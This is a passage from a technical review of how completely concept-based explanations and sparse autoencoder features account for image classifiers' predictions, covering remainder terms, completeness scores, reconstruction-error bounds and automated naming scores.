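| (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| (1, 0.5, 6) | 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 19.5 | 62% |

The class weights split the same way in every row, but the unnamed share of the score ranges from nothing to well over half.

The split also depends on which concepts are listed. Real concept directions usually overlap, as "hedge" and "plant" might, so adding one concept can reduce the amount assigned to another.

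### How large the remainder was

For a picture the network classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for 21.0% of the score. Six other concepts, including "palm", "tail" and "sheep", accounted for another 33.0%, and the remainder was 46.0%. For a picture of a living room, "wall" accounted for 24.8%, "sofa" for 9.3% and "table" for 6.3%, with a remainder of 40.2%.

Both illustrations had smaller remainders than average. The mean remainder across the explanations for a ResNet-50 scene classifier was 65.9%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the named concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. The paper does not define this percentage precisely. If it is a share of the class score, the concepts account for about a third of the score. If it is the length of r relative to the length of w, the remainder accounts for 0.659², or about 43%, of the squared length, and the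 concepts account for the other 57%.

Random directions would also explain part of a weight vector. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 units, so 660 random perpendicular directions would capture about 32% of the vector's squared length on average, or 16% if only positive coefficients were allowed. A short list chosen from those directions would capture less. The remainder was published without such a random baseline for comparison.

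Labelling more concepts should shrink the remainder, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it might never reach zero, since decisions may depend on visual features that match no human concept. Even a remainder of zero would not prove that the concepts explain the prediction, because if negative amounts were allowed, any 2,048 independent directions could reproduce the class weights exactly, whatever they represented.

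The named part is also uncertain, because the small classifiers detect concepts imperfectly. Their mean average precision, a standard measure of detection where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on ResNet-50 and 0.63 on AlexNet. When a VGG-16 network correctly recognised a crosswalk in one picture, the concept "airplane" was among the main contributors to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that the network may have been right for the wrong reason. It could also mean that the "airplane" direction responds to something else in street scenes.

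Online raters found these explanations more reasonable, on average, than plain heatmaps or heatmaps labelled by Network Dissection. But each explanation contained at most four heatmaps, so raters saw only the strongest contributions. They could prefer an explanation even if named concepts didn't account for most of the score.

### Making everything else one more component

Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, start from the activations instead of a list of labels. They group activation vectors from many places in a set of pictures using *sparse subspace clustering*, which looks for vectors that can be rebuilt from a few others in the same group. The main directions of variation within a group define a concept. Each concept usually has dozens of directions, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave each concept one.

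Everything perpendicular to all the concepts becomes one further component, the *orthogonal complement*. Each activation vector is exactly the sum of its parts in the concepts and its part in the complement. If only averaging and a weighted sum follow the layer, the class score splits exactly as well:

class score = contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept n + contribution of the complement + constant

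The parts of Zhou and colleagues' split also sum to the whole once you include the remainder. MCD gives the unnamed part its own activation map and example pictures, so a person can inspect it like any other component.

The researchers call this a *completeness relation*, meaning that no part of the score is missing from the sum. It would hold even if the algorithm had found a single useless concept, because the complement would supply the rest, so it doesn't show how much of the sum comes from named concepts.

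A separate *concept completeness score* measures how much of the class's weight vector lies within the discovered concepts:

completeness = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

The vertical bars denote length, and w⊥ is the part of the weights in the complement. In the living room example, |w|² is 54 and the remainder's squared length is 4, so the formula gives a score of 0.93. But for the third picture, the remainder supplied 62% of the class score. The formula uses only the weights, so it cannot reflect how strongly a picture activates the unnamed part.

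For a photograph of a police van, by contrast, all five concepts contributed positively to the score, and only the complement, which covered mainly the background, contributed negatively. Vielhaben and colleagues suggested names for the concepts, such as "blue lights", "building" and "tires". They had chosen enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, which leaves half of the squared weight in the complement.

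They then compared how many concepts different grouping methods need to reach 0.5, using ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure. The last column is the product of the two averages before it, so it is approximate.

| Method | Concepts needed | Directions per concept | Directions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| K-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
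| Principal component analysis | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Principal component analysis finds single perpendicular directions with the most variance. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that it needs 30 times as many concepts as their method, which makes the explanation much longer. But it needs fewer directions in total. Their method produces a shorter list because it groups about 44 directions into each concept, so a single name has to fit all of them.

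A concept's activation map shows how much of the activation lies in the concept's bundle of 44 directions, but not which of those directions it follows. Two pictures can therefore activate a concept equally even though the concept contributes positively to the prediction for one and negatively for the other. The average correlation between the activation maps and the positive parts of the contribution maps was only 0.45.

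Completeness also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for a ResNet-50 with its original training and 0.49 for the newer version of the same network. Over the ten classes, the newer version scored lower with 30 concepts than the original did with three, although it was slightly more accurate (84% compared with 80%). A low score can therefore result from a richer set of activations or from a poor search for concepts.

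### Completeness measured by recovering the prediction

Weight-based measures work only where the rest of the network is linear. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that works at any layer. It replaces the layer's activations with ones rebuilt from concept scores alone and measures how much accuracy survives:

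1. At each place in the picture, multiply the activation vector by each concept direction. Set results below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest to a standard length. These are the concept scores.
2. Pass the concept scores for the whole picture through a learned map, g, which converts them back into a full set of activations.
3. Feed the rebuilt activations to the remaining layers of the original network, which stay unchanged.
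4. Train g to make the resulting predictions as accurate as possible, and measure the accuracy on validation pictures.

The *completeness score* is then

η = (A_g − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

where A_g is the best accuracy that any g can reach from the concept scores, A_f is the accuracy of the original network and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time, random guessing 2% and the version rebuilt from concepts 86%, the score is 84/88, or 0.95. In practice, nobody can search every possible g, so Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units.

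Completeness measures a whole set of concepts, and leaving out a single concept can lower it from 1 to 0. Suppose a class depends on whether an odd number of ten features are present, and each feature is present independently with a 50% chance. All ten features together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the tenth always decides whether the count is odd. Each feature alone also scores 0, so adding up separate scores would give 0 for the full set instead of 1.

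Accuracy here means agreement with the true labels, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that the rebuilt network makes the same predictions as the original. Two versions that are each 90% accurate could make their errors on different pictures and so disagree on 20% of all pictures. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, therefore replace the true labels with the model's own outputs when they analyse the score.

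### Tests on shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to discover concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept directions and g together to improve the predictions. An extra term in the objective keeps the concepts distinct and moves each direction closer to the activations of its nearest image patches, which should make the concepts easier to recognise.

The first test used artificial pictures with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the 15 labels the network had to predict. Each method returned five directions. Participants saw the ten patches closest to each direction and chose the shape they had in common. Each method was tested by eight of the 20 participants.

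| Method | Correct shapes identified, out of 5 | Automatic match with the true shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based discovery | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 0.74 |

ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images, found 2.75 shapes in its usual version, which uses irregular image segments instead of square patches. The other methods often found the same shape twice or mixed two shapes in one direction. These results are strong evidence that the algorithm can recover known concepts, but the participants chose from a list of 15 plain shapes, which is much easier than naming whatever a network has learned from photographs.

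The photographs came from Animals with Attributes, which covers 50 kinds of animal. The network was 90% accurate. The algorithm produced 70 concepts, and 53 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Completeness was higher than for any alternative and stayed above 0.9 over a range of settings. Grass was one concept that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Other concepts looked like an oval head with large dark eyes, a sky or ocean view, and grey ground. Yeh and colleagues judged most of the concepts they inspected to be meaningful, but they did not count how many of the 53 a person could name.

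Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. This means the version rebuilt from the concepts was right about 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the network and 50% for random guessing. Two concepts corresponded to negative phrases and two to mostly positive ones. Adding phrases typical of the first negative concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, so this concept affects the output. However, a network that only separates positive reviews from negative ones may need little more than one direction, so four concepts can be nearly complete for that decision without capturing much else about the text.

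Concepts that people choose in advance can score just as well. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of language models that read restaurant reviews, used directions for food, service, ambiance and noise. With the same kind of 500-unit map, the four directions together had a completeness above 0.9 for every model.

### How reconstruction error limits incompleteness

Searching for the best g is awkward because a low score may just mean that training failed to find it. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit that avoids the search. They consider methods with an *encoder*, which turns activations into concept scores, and a *decoder*, which turns the scores back into activations. Three errors matter, each a root mean square over the same pictures:

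- *Reconstruction error* (RE) is the distance between the original activations and the decoded ones.
- *Fidelity error* (FE) is the difference between the network's original outputs and its outputs from the decoded activations.
- *Model completeness error* (MCE) is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

The result is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The first inequality holds because decoding the concept scores and then running the rest of the network is one function of those scores, and the best function does at least as well. The second requires that changing the activations by some distance never changes the output of the rest of the network by more than L times that distance. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, some function of the concept scores recovers the outputs with an error of at most 1.

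For a single class score computed by the last linear layer, L is the length of the class's weight vector. Deeper parts of a network also have such a limit, but multiplying the limits of many layers can give a number too large to be useful. The result does not apply to methods that only detect chosen concepts and have no decoder. When reconstruction is perfect, the completeness error is zero whatever L is. MCD reconstructs perfectly if the complement counts as a concept. If researchers discard the complement, it becomes reconstruction error.

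If L is not large, a low reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the concepts retain most of the information that affects the output. They may still retain it when the error is high, because the missing part of the activation may be irrelevant to the output.

Kůr and colleagues tested the limit on ResNet-50 with five methods of finding concepts and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error before the last layer was about a quarter of the limit. One step earlier, where the layer still has 49 positions, the error was about a tenth of the limit, because errors at different positions partly cancelled when the network averaged them.

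The decoded scores for the predicted classes were still typically off by about 6. An error of 6 in one class score, with the others fixed, multiplies or divides the odds of that class against any other by about 400. The guarantee was correct in every test, but 50 concepts or fewer left much of the output unexplained.

### Explaining the variance or explaining the prediction

The measures can give opposite results, even in a layer with only two activations. Suppose the activations are independent, with mean zero and variances 9 and 1. The class score equals the second activation, and the classifier outputs "yes" when that score is positive. One candidate concept matches the first activation exactly, and another matches the second.

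| Measure | Concept matches the first activation | Concept matches the second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 90% | 10% |
| Completeness from predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness from weights | 0 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 1 | 3 |
| Limit on completeness error (L = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Actual completeness error | 1 | 0 |

A reconstruction from the first concept reproduces 9 of the 10 units of variance but predicts the class no better than a coin toss. A reconstruction from the second reproduces only 1 unit but predicts the class perfectly. Kůr and colleagues' limit on the error holds for both concepts, but for the second the limit is 3 and the actual error is 0. Someone who chose the concept with the lower limit would therefore choose the first, which is useless for predicting the class.

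Counting names would not separate them, since either concept names one activation out of two.

The two completeness measures agree here only because the class does not depend on one of the activations. Suppose instead that the score is the first activation plus three times the second. The squared weights are 1 and 9, so by weight the first concept is 10% complete. But it explains 90% of the activations' variance, which makes up for its smaller weight, so it produces half of the variance in the score. If both activations follow a bell curve, the first one alone predicts the answer correctly 75% of the time, which is a completeness of 0.5.

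Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, address this problem with a version of principal component analysis that looks for the directions that contribute most to the output on average, instead of those with the most variance. In the original example, standard principal component analysis would choose the first activation. Given pictures of the class, where the second activation is positive, their version would choose the second.

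Their related method divides the output into several components. For the class "basketball" in a VGG-16 network, the components corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Searching by contribution makes the concepts less likely to describe activity the classifier doesn't use, but a person still has to recognise what each component shows.

### Whether a flexible map can overstate completeness

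The learned map g can use any information in the concept scores, including information that the concepts' names do not convey. Suppose one direction looks like "fur" and its score is usually about 0.2 for rabbits, 0.5 for foxes and 0.8 for bears. A flexible g can learn these ranges and rebuild each animal's activations. If the rescaling step leaves the values intact, completeness is close to 1, even though a person who knew only that the picture contained fur could not tell the three animals apart.

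The risk grows with the number of scores. In a layer with 49 positions, 53 concepts give 2,597 scores per picture. If there were as many independent concept directions as units, and no threshold or rescaling, the scores would determine the activations exactly, so completeness would be 1 even for random directions.

Yeh and colleagues' results suggest that a flexible map is not enough to produce high completeness scores. When they removed the completeness term from their search but kept the same kind of map, the concepts scored much lower. The map's output also has to pass through the network's own remaining layers, and the map cannot recover information missing from the concept scores, as the example with ten features shows.

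Kůr and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the fixed decoder and last layer with functions trained to recover the outputs, including a small neural network. The trained functions lowered the error by at most about 9%, and for some concept sets they made no difference. But the tests used at most 50 concepts and measured errors in the class scores of an ImageNet model, so such functions could still help more with larger concept sets or easier tasks.

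The random-guess baseline can be a bigger problem than the map. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the simplest case, in which one concept is either present or absent and the model answers yes or no. The best g then gives the model's more common answer when the concept is present and its more common answer when the concept is absent. Suppose stripes appear in 20% of pictures, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Knowing whether a picture has stripes is enough to predict the model's answer 94% of the time. With random guessing at 50%, completeness is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.88.

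A concept with no information would also score well, because the model labels only 22% of all pictures "zebra". Always predicting "not zebra" matches the model's output 78% of the time, which gives a completeness of 0.56. Replacing the 50% baseline with 78% lowers the score to 0.73 for stripes and to zero for the uninformative concept. A fair report of completeness would include this baseline and the score for an equal number of random directions.

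Even a properly measured score shows only that the concepts are *sufficient* to predict the output, as Feng and colleagues put it. The network may compute the output from something else that usually occurs with them. If foxes in the data always stood on snow, a "snow" score could predict the output "fox" whether or not the network used the snow. The splits by Zhou and colleagues and by Vielhaben and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they use the class weights that the network applies.

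### Whether discovered concepts count before anyone names them

Zhou and colleagues began with labels, so every part of the score outside the remainder has a name. MCD and the completeness-based search begin without labels, as does the method in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023). This method rotates a layer's axes so that only a few of the new directions respond strongly at any one place in an image, much as a patch of a red car is "car" and "red" but not "plane", "sky" or "white". Afterward, a person inspects the directions and names them, or a program labels them, as in Network Dissection.

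A direction that nobody has named adds nothing to coverage, even if much of the prediction depends on it. Yeh and colleagues note that if completeness is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may rely on features that are hard to explain. Vielhaben and colleagues avoid pushing their concepts towards human meaning because that could make a model "appear more interpretable than it actually is".

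Unnamed concepts are common in newer work too. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tests *concept bottleneck models*, networks that make each prediction from a list of concept scores, including versions that learn the concepts without labels. Deleting a few of the most influential concepts usually reduced accuracy sharply, and *CBM-Bench* concludes that these models are "largely output-complete". The drop shows that predictions depend on a small number of scores. But in a strict bottleneck, every prediction passes through the concept scores by design, so completeness is guaranteed whatever the concepts represent.

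Researchers could report two figures, one for all the discovered concepts and one for only those that people can name. Apart from errors in training g, removing the unnamed concepts can't raise either completeness score, so the second figure can't exceed the first. The difference could be large. In the example with ten features, failing to name just one would reduce the named completeness from 1 to 0.

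## Sparse autoencoders: activations reconstructed but not always named

Many researchers who look for concepts without using labels now use sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns components, usually called *features*, to reconstruct the activation, and a person or a language model then tries to name them. The features may fail to reconstruct part of the activation, and some of the features that reconstruct the rest may mean nothing to anyone. Studies of image models usually report how much the features fail to reconstruct, but they often leave out how much is reconstructed by features that nobody can name, which seems to be much larger.

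### From an activation to a list of features

The *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths z, and the *decoder* turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The decoder therefore adds up the directions d₁ to dₘ in proportion to their strengths:

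x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b₂

The full set of directions, called the *dictionary*, usually contains more directions than there are units. Sharma used 8,192 directions for the 768 channels of the aircraft classifier. The extra directions are included because a network may represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, while any one picture contains only a few of those concepts.

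Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is five times the third direction, so that feature alone reconstructs it exactly. For the activation (4, 3), the best single feature is again the third, which at a strength of 4.8 gives (2.88, 3.84) and leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained. Adding the first feature at a strength of 1.12 reduces this to about 3%.

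Without a limit on the number of active features, an autoencoder could give every unit two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. With 768 units, these 1,536 features would reproduce every activation perfectly but would be no easier to name than the units. Training therefore has to favour fewer active features, and researchers do this in several ways. Sharma adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to 0.01 times the average feature strength. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. *Matching pursuit*, as in the example, repeatedly picks the feature that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. A stricter limit leaves a person with fewer features to name in each picture but makes the reconstruction worse.

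### What the features fail to rebuild

Sharma reports an explained variance of 0.9978 for the aircraft activations, which leaves about 0.2% of the variance unexplained, but does not report how many features were active at each place.

The gap is much larger in a study that fixed the length of the list. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK autoencoders on several image models, including DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. These are the residuals for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes:

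| Image model | Features in dictionary | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 base | 8,192 | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| DINOv2 base | 16,384 | 0.355 | 0.314 | 0.268 |
| DINOv2 large | 8,192 | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.322 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8,192 | 0.330 | 0.274 | 0.222 |

The appendix with these figures does not say whether the residual is a length or a squared length. The researchers scale every activation vector to length 1, so if 0.392 is a length, the missing piece holds about 15% of the squared length. If it is a squared length, the missing share is 39%. The figures don't convert directly into explained variance, which measures distances from the average activation instead of from zero. On either reading, though, far more is missing than in the aircraft study.

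Bangachev and colleagues describe the residuals as small and take this as evidence that each picture has only a few relevant attributes. But for DINOv2 base, allowing four times as many active features removed less than a quarter of the residual. Either much of the activation is spread over many weak features, or it does not fit this kind of sum.

### Replacing a vision transformer's activations

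Unexplained variance matters more if it changes what the network does. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and keeps a running activation vector for each one, which every layer reads and adds to. In 2025, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* showed how to rewrite these vectors as features. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders for each layer of three models, choosing settings that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. They then estimated how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next.

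The full replacement loses nothing, because every layer also has an *error term* that holds whatever the features failed to rebuild. The loss comes when researchers keep only the most important features for a picture, called a *circuit*, to make the explanation short enough to read. They measured the *faithfulness* of a circuit as

faithfulness = (score from the circuit − score from an empty circuit) / (score from the full model − score from an empty circuit)

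where the score is the class score minus the average score of all classes. A circuit that preserves the full score has a faithfulness of 100%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

| Contents of the circuit | Standard vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Most important units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
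| Most important features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The feature circuits lost about 6% of the score in the standard transformer and 15 to 18% in the other two models. The method also discards where in the picture each feature was active, because it averages the feature over all patches, and it skips the internal steps by which the transformer moves information between patches.

A circuit can also include error terms. In the circuit for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, one node was the error term of an earlier layer. A faithfulness of 94% therefore does not mean that features, let alone named features, account for 94% of the score.

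### Why explained variance is not coverage

Suppose an autoencoder explains 95% of a layer's variance with 32 active features per picture, and a person can name eight of them. If the features do not overlap and the named ones account for 30% of the variance, the unnamed ones account for 65%, and the remaining 5% is reconstruction error. A better autoencoder might explain 99% of the variance and leave the named share at 30%.

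The aircraft study has the same gap. Sharma looked through the 100 features with the strongest top activations and published interpretations of eight, or 0.1% of the dictionary. Sharma chose these eight partly because they were easy to interpret. People could probably name many more features, but Sharma did not count them.

Kůr and colleagues proved that a low reconstruction error limits how much of the prediction the features can miss. But the limit is the same whether or not anyone understands the features.

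Human ratings give a more direct answer. In the transformer study, people rated 640 examples per layer as interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no") without knowing whether each came from a feature or a single unit. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found features more interpretable than units in every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those near the start or end. Some seemed to respond to things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. These took a lot of effort to recognise, so a hurried annotator might well have left them unnamed.

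### Scoring a name by predicting activations

People cannot rate every feature in a dictionary of thousands, so researchers have tried to automate the test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, from September 2026, adapts a method from language models, based on the same idea as the simulation test for neurons described earlier. It scores each feature in four steps:

1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each of the 16 patches.
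2. Find the ten pictures that activate the feature most. Show a language model the captions from five of them, with the feature's activation on each patch, and ask what the active patches have in common.
3. Give the model this answer and the captions from the other five pictures, plus five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on each patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

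The researchers applied this to DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. They used the pictures from the bird study, 100 classes of ImageNet, and Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of many kinds of object. For each model and collection, they trained three types of autoencoder, each with 12,288 features. Each row below summarises the nine combinations of model and collection, with averages calculated from the published scores.

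| Type of autoencoder | Active features per patch | Explained variance | Average naming score | Range of naming scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature strength | about 6,100 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Even at the best score, 0.43, the names predict only about 19% of the variation in activations. Better reconstruction did not consistently come with higher naming scores. The combination with the lowest explained variance, 89%, had the second-highest naming score, 0.42. A TopK autoencoder on the same transformer explained 95% of the variance in the bird pictures, but its names scored only 0.02.

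The first two types of autoencoder were hardly sparse. They used thousands of active features to rebuild vectors of 384 or 768 numbers, more than the useless solution with two features per unit would need. Their good reconstruction is therefore unsurprising, and their low naming scores may not apply to the more common TopK autoencoders, which have 32 or 64 active features. The matching pursuit results are a fairer test of the approach.

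The scores also cover only the 200 features with the highest average activation in each autoencoder, or 1.6% of the dictionary. These features are likely to be common, and most of the frequent words in their names were generic. Rarer features could be easier to name because they are more specific, or harder because they have fewer clear examples.

As with the simulation test for neurons, a feature with a low score may still have a recognisable meaning. In this test, the captioning model may also leave out the detail that matters, or the grid may cut an object in half. Some of the higher scores may be inflated, because half of the test pictures came from the feature's strongest activations, and correlation became unreliable with this kind of sample in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier.

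### The user study

The researchers also checked the method against people, using two matching pursuit features from the bird pictures, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five pictures with the activation marked on each patch and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted whether the activation was low, medium or high on each patch of ten more pictures.

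| Feature | Language model's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Pictures that were easy for the language model also tended to be easy for people, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 pictures. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, because there were so few pictures.

Both features were easy to name and scored well above average, so the study is weak evidence about features with low scores. The results also exclude 5 of the 21 participants because their explanations of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Excluding them makes sense for testing the language model's predictions, but without them the study can't measure how often people fail to name a feature.

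### Disagreement among the usual measures

Other studies often judge autoencoders by measures that need neither names nor people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared six such measures with the naming score across the 27 combinations. These included explained variance, the share of features that are active, the similarity between the two most similar directions in the dictionary, and the *monosemanticity score*, which is high when the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another.

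According to the abstract, the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the naming score. In the detailed results, however, three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, only one of them in the direction the researchers expected. None of the three pairs included the naming score or the monosemanticity score.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the measures work. One of them, *connectivity*, is the share of feature pairs that are active together in at least one picture. It equalled 1.0 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it had little variation to correlate with the other measures. The study's version of the monosemanticity score divides by the total number of picture pairs, including pairs that do not activate the feature. A feature that responded fully to 1% of the pictures would score only about 0.0001, even if those pictures were nearly identical.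 Rare features therefore get low scores however consistent they are, and the measure's disagreement with the naming score is weak evidence about which features people can understand.

### Starting from annotated concepts

Researchers can start with a list of concepts and look for features that match, instead of asking for a name for each feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this with the 312 attributes in the bird collection and the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, usually with 32 features active per picture.

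They count a feature as active whenever its strength is above zero and compare the active pictures with those that have the concept. The score is F₁, which combines precision and recall:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A concept may be split across several features, so the method can also combine up to three. It first picks the feature that best matches the concept, with extra weight on precision. It then sets aside the pictures this feature accounts for and looks for another feature that matches the rest. It stops early if adding a feature no longer improves F₁.

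Suppose ten of 100 birds have a striped belly. One feature is active on five of them and no other birds, for an F₁ of 0.67. A second is active on four of the remaining five and on one bird with a plain belly, for an F₁ of 0.53. Predicting a striped belly whenever either feature is active correctly identifies nine of the ten birds, with one false positive, and raises F₁ to 0.90.

Combining features consistently worked better than using only the best one. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute in one autoencoder trained on birds, half of the attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that the autoencoder had not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten.

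A larger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. On COCO, when they matched each concept to up to ten features, one type of autoencoder scored 0.34 above this baseline with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. For an upper limit, they trained a simple classifier for each concept directly on the original activations. Every autoencoder scored well below this limit on the bird attributes, so the matched features missed some of the information about those attributes in the activations.

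These scores also do not measure the share of features that have names. With 80 concepts and up to three features for each, at most 240 features can match a COCO concept, or about 6% of a dictionary of 4,096. The other features do not affect the score. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent simple visual patterns or backgrounds that matter to the model, but they did not test this.

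### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a concept because the two usually occur together. The four pictures that most activated one feature matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, but one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which one attribute changes (for example, a plain breast becomes spotted), and 2,534 pairs of COCO pictures, in which one kind of object disappears.

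Their score for the bird pairs is

alignment = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

The change is 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if they do not change. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the alignment is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. For COCO, only the second term applies.

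A higher matching score did not always mean better alignment. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations of birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, but alignment peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, alignment also fell in several types of autoencoder when the dictionary became very large. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, with 16 or 32 active features. The best size probably also depends on the number of training pictures. On the small bird collection, some large autoencoders became worse at reconstructing new pictures, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

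The edits and the features were both imperfect. People rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had accepted. When one attribute was edited, the features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off 21% of the time for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but for birds it is about one in five.

### Checks against random baselines

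A measure of interpretability should give a trained autoencoder a higher score than one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues tested this with an untrained autoencoder and random activations. Their matching scores fell clearly in both cases, and alignment fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of whether similar pictures stay close together after encoding.

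The naming score passed a similar check. Shuffling the captions among patches lowered the average score for one autoencoder from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model was using the captions and not just predicting a typical pattern of activations. In the last layer of DINOv2, the features of the autoencoder with a penalty on feature strength were only slightly easier to name than the original units. Their names scored 0.35 on the bird pictures, compared with 0.28 for names of the original units.

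Sharma used random baselines to test whether eight selected aircraft features matter to the classifier. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest activation lowered the score of the correct class by 4.5 on average and changed 22% of predictions. Blurring a random area of the same size lowered the score by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of predictions. This comparison may overstate how much the features matter, because a random area is more likely to contain sky or runway.

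Removing the features themselves had far less effect. Removing one everywhere in the picture lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average and changed no predictions. Removing a random feature had almost no effect, but most random features were probably inactive in that picture. The selected features therefore mark areas that matter for the classification, but each accounts for only a small part of the evidence there. Naming a feature "fuselage windows" explains much less of the prediction than the blurring test suggests.

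### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Low coverage matters less when the aim is to discover one important concept rather than explain the whole network. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers do not know in advance which concept to look for. They accept that other methods often work better for known concepts. In 113 text classification tasks, for example, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activations. They suggest this is because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from.

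Someone has to propose a concept before a classifier can be built for it. An autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concepts without a list to start from, and researchers can then search for those that predict an outcome. Peng and colleagues cite studies that used this approach to find which topics and phrasings predict engagement with news headlines, and which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer beforehand, even if it is familiar once found.

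Most of their evidence comes from text, but the aircraft features also fit the argument. Few people would have listed flap track fairings as a concept to test, but with the autoencoder, a person only had to recognise them afterward.

The transformer study shows how a single named feature can be useful. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one picture of a freight car included a graffiti feature. The researchers repeated this search for seven classes and switched off the misleading feature they found in each. They measured how well the class score separated real members of the class from pictures that contained only the misleading cue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached a separation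 of 0.917.

However, Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported misleading cues for these seven classes, so the researchers knew there was something to find. A harder test would use classes with no known problems, where a person has to notice the important feature among thousands of others. If nobody can name that feature, or if it is part of the error term, the search will miss it.
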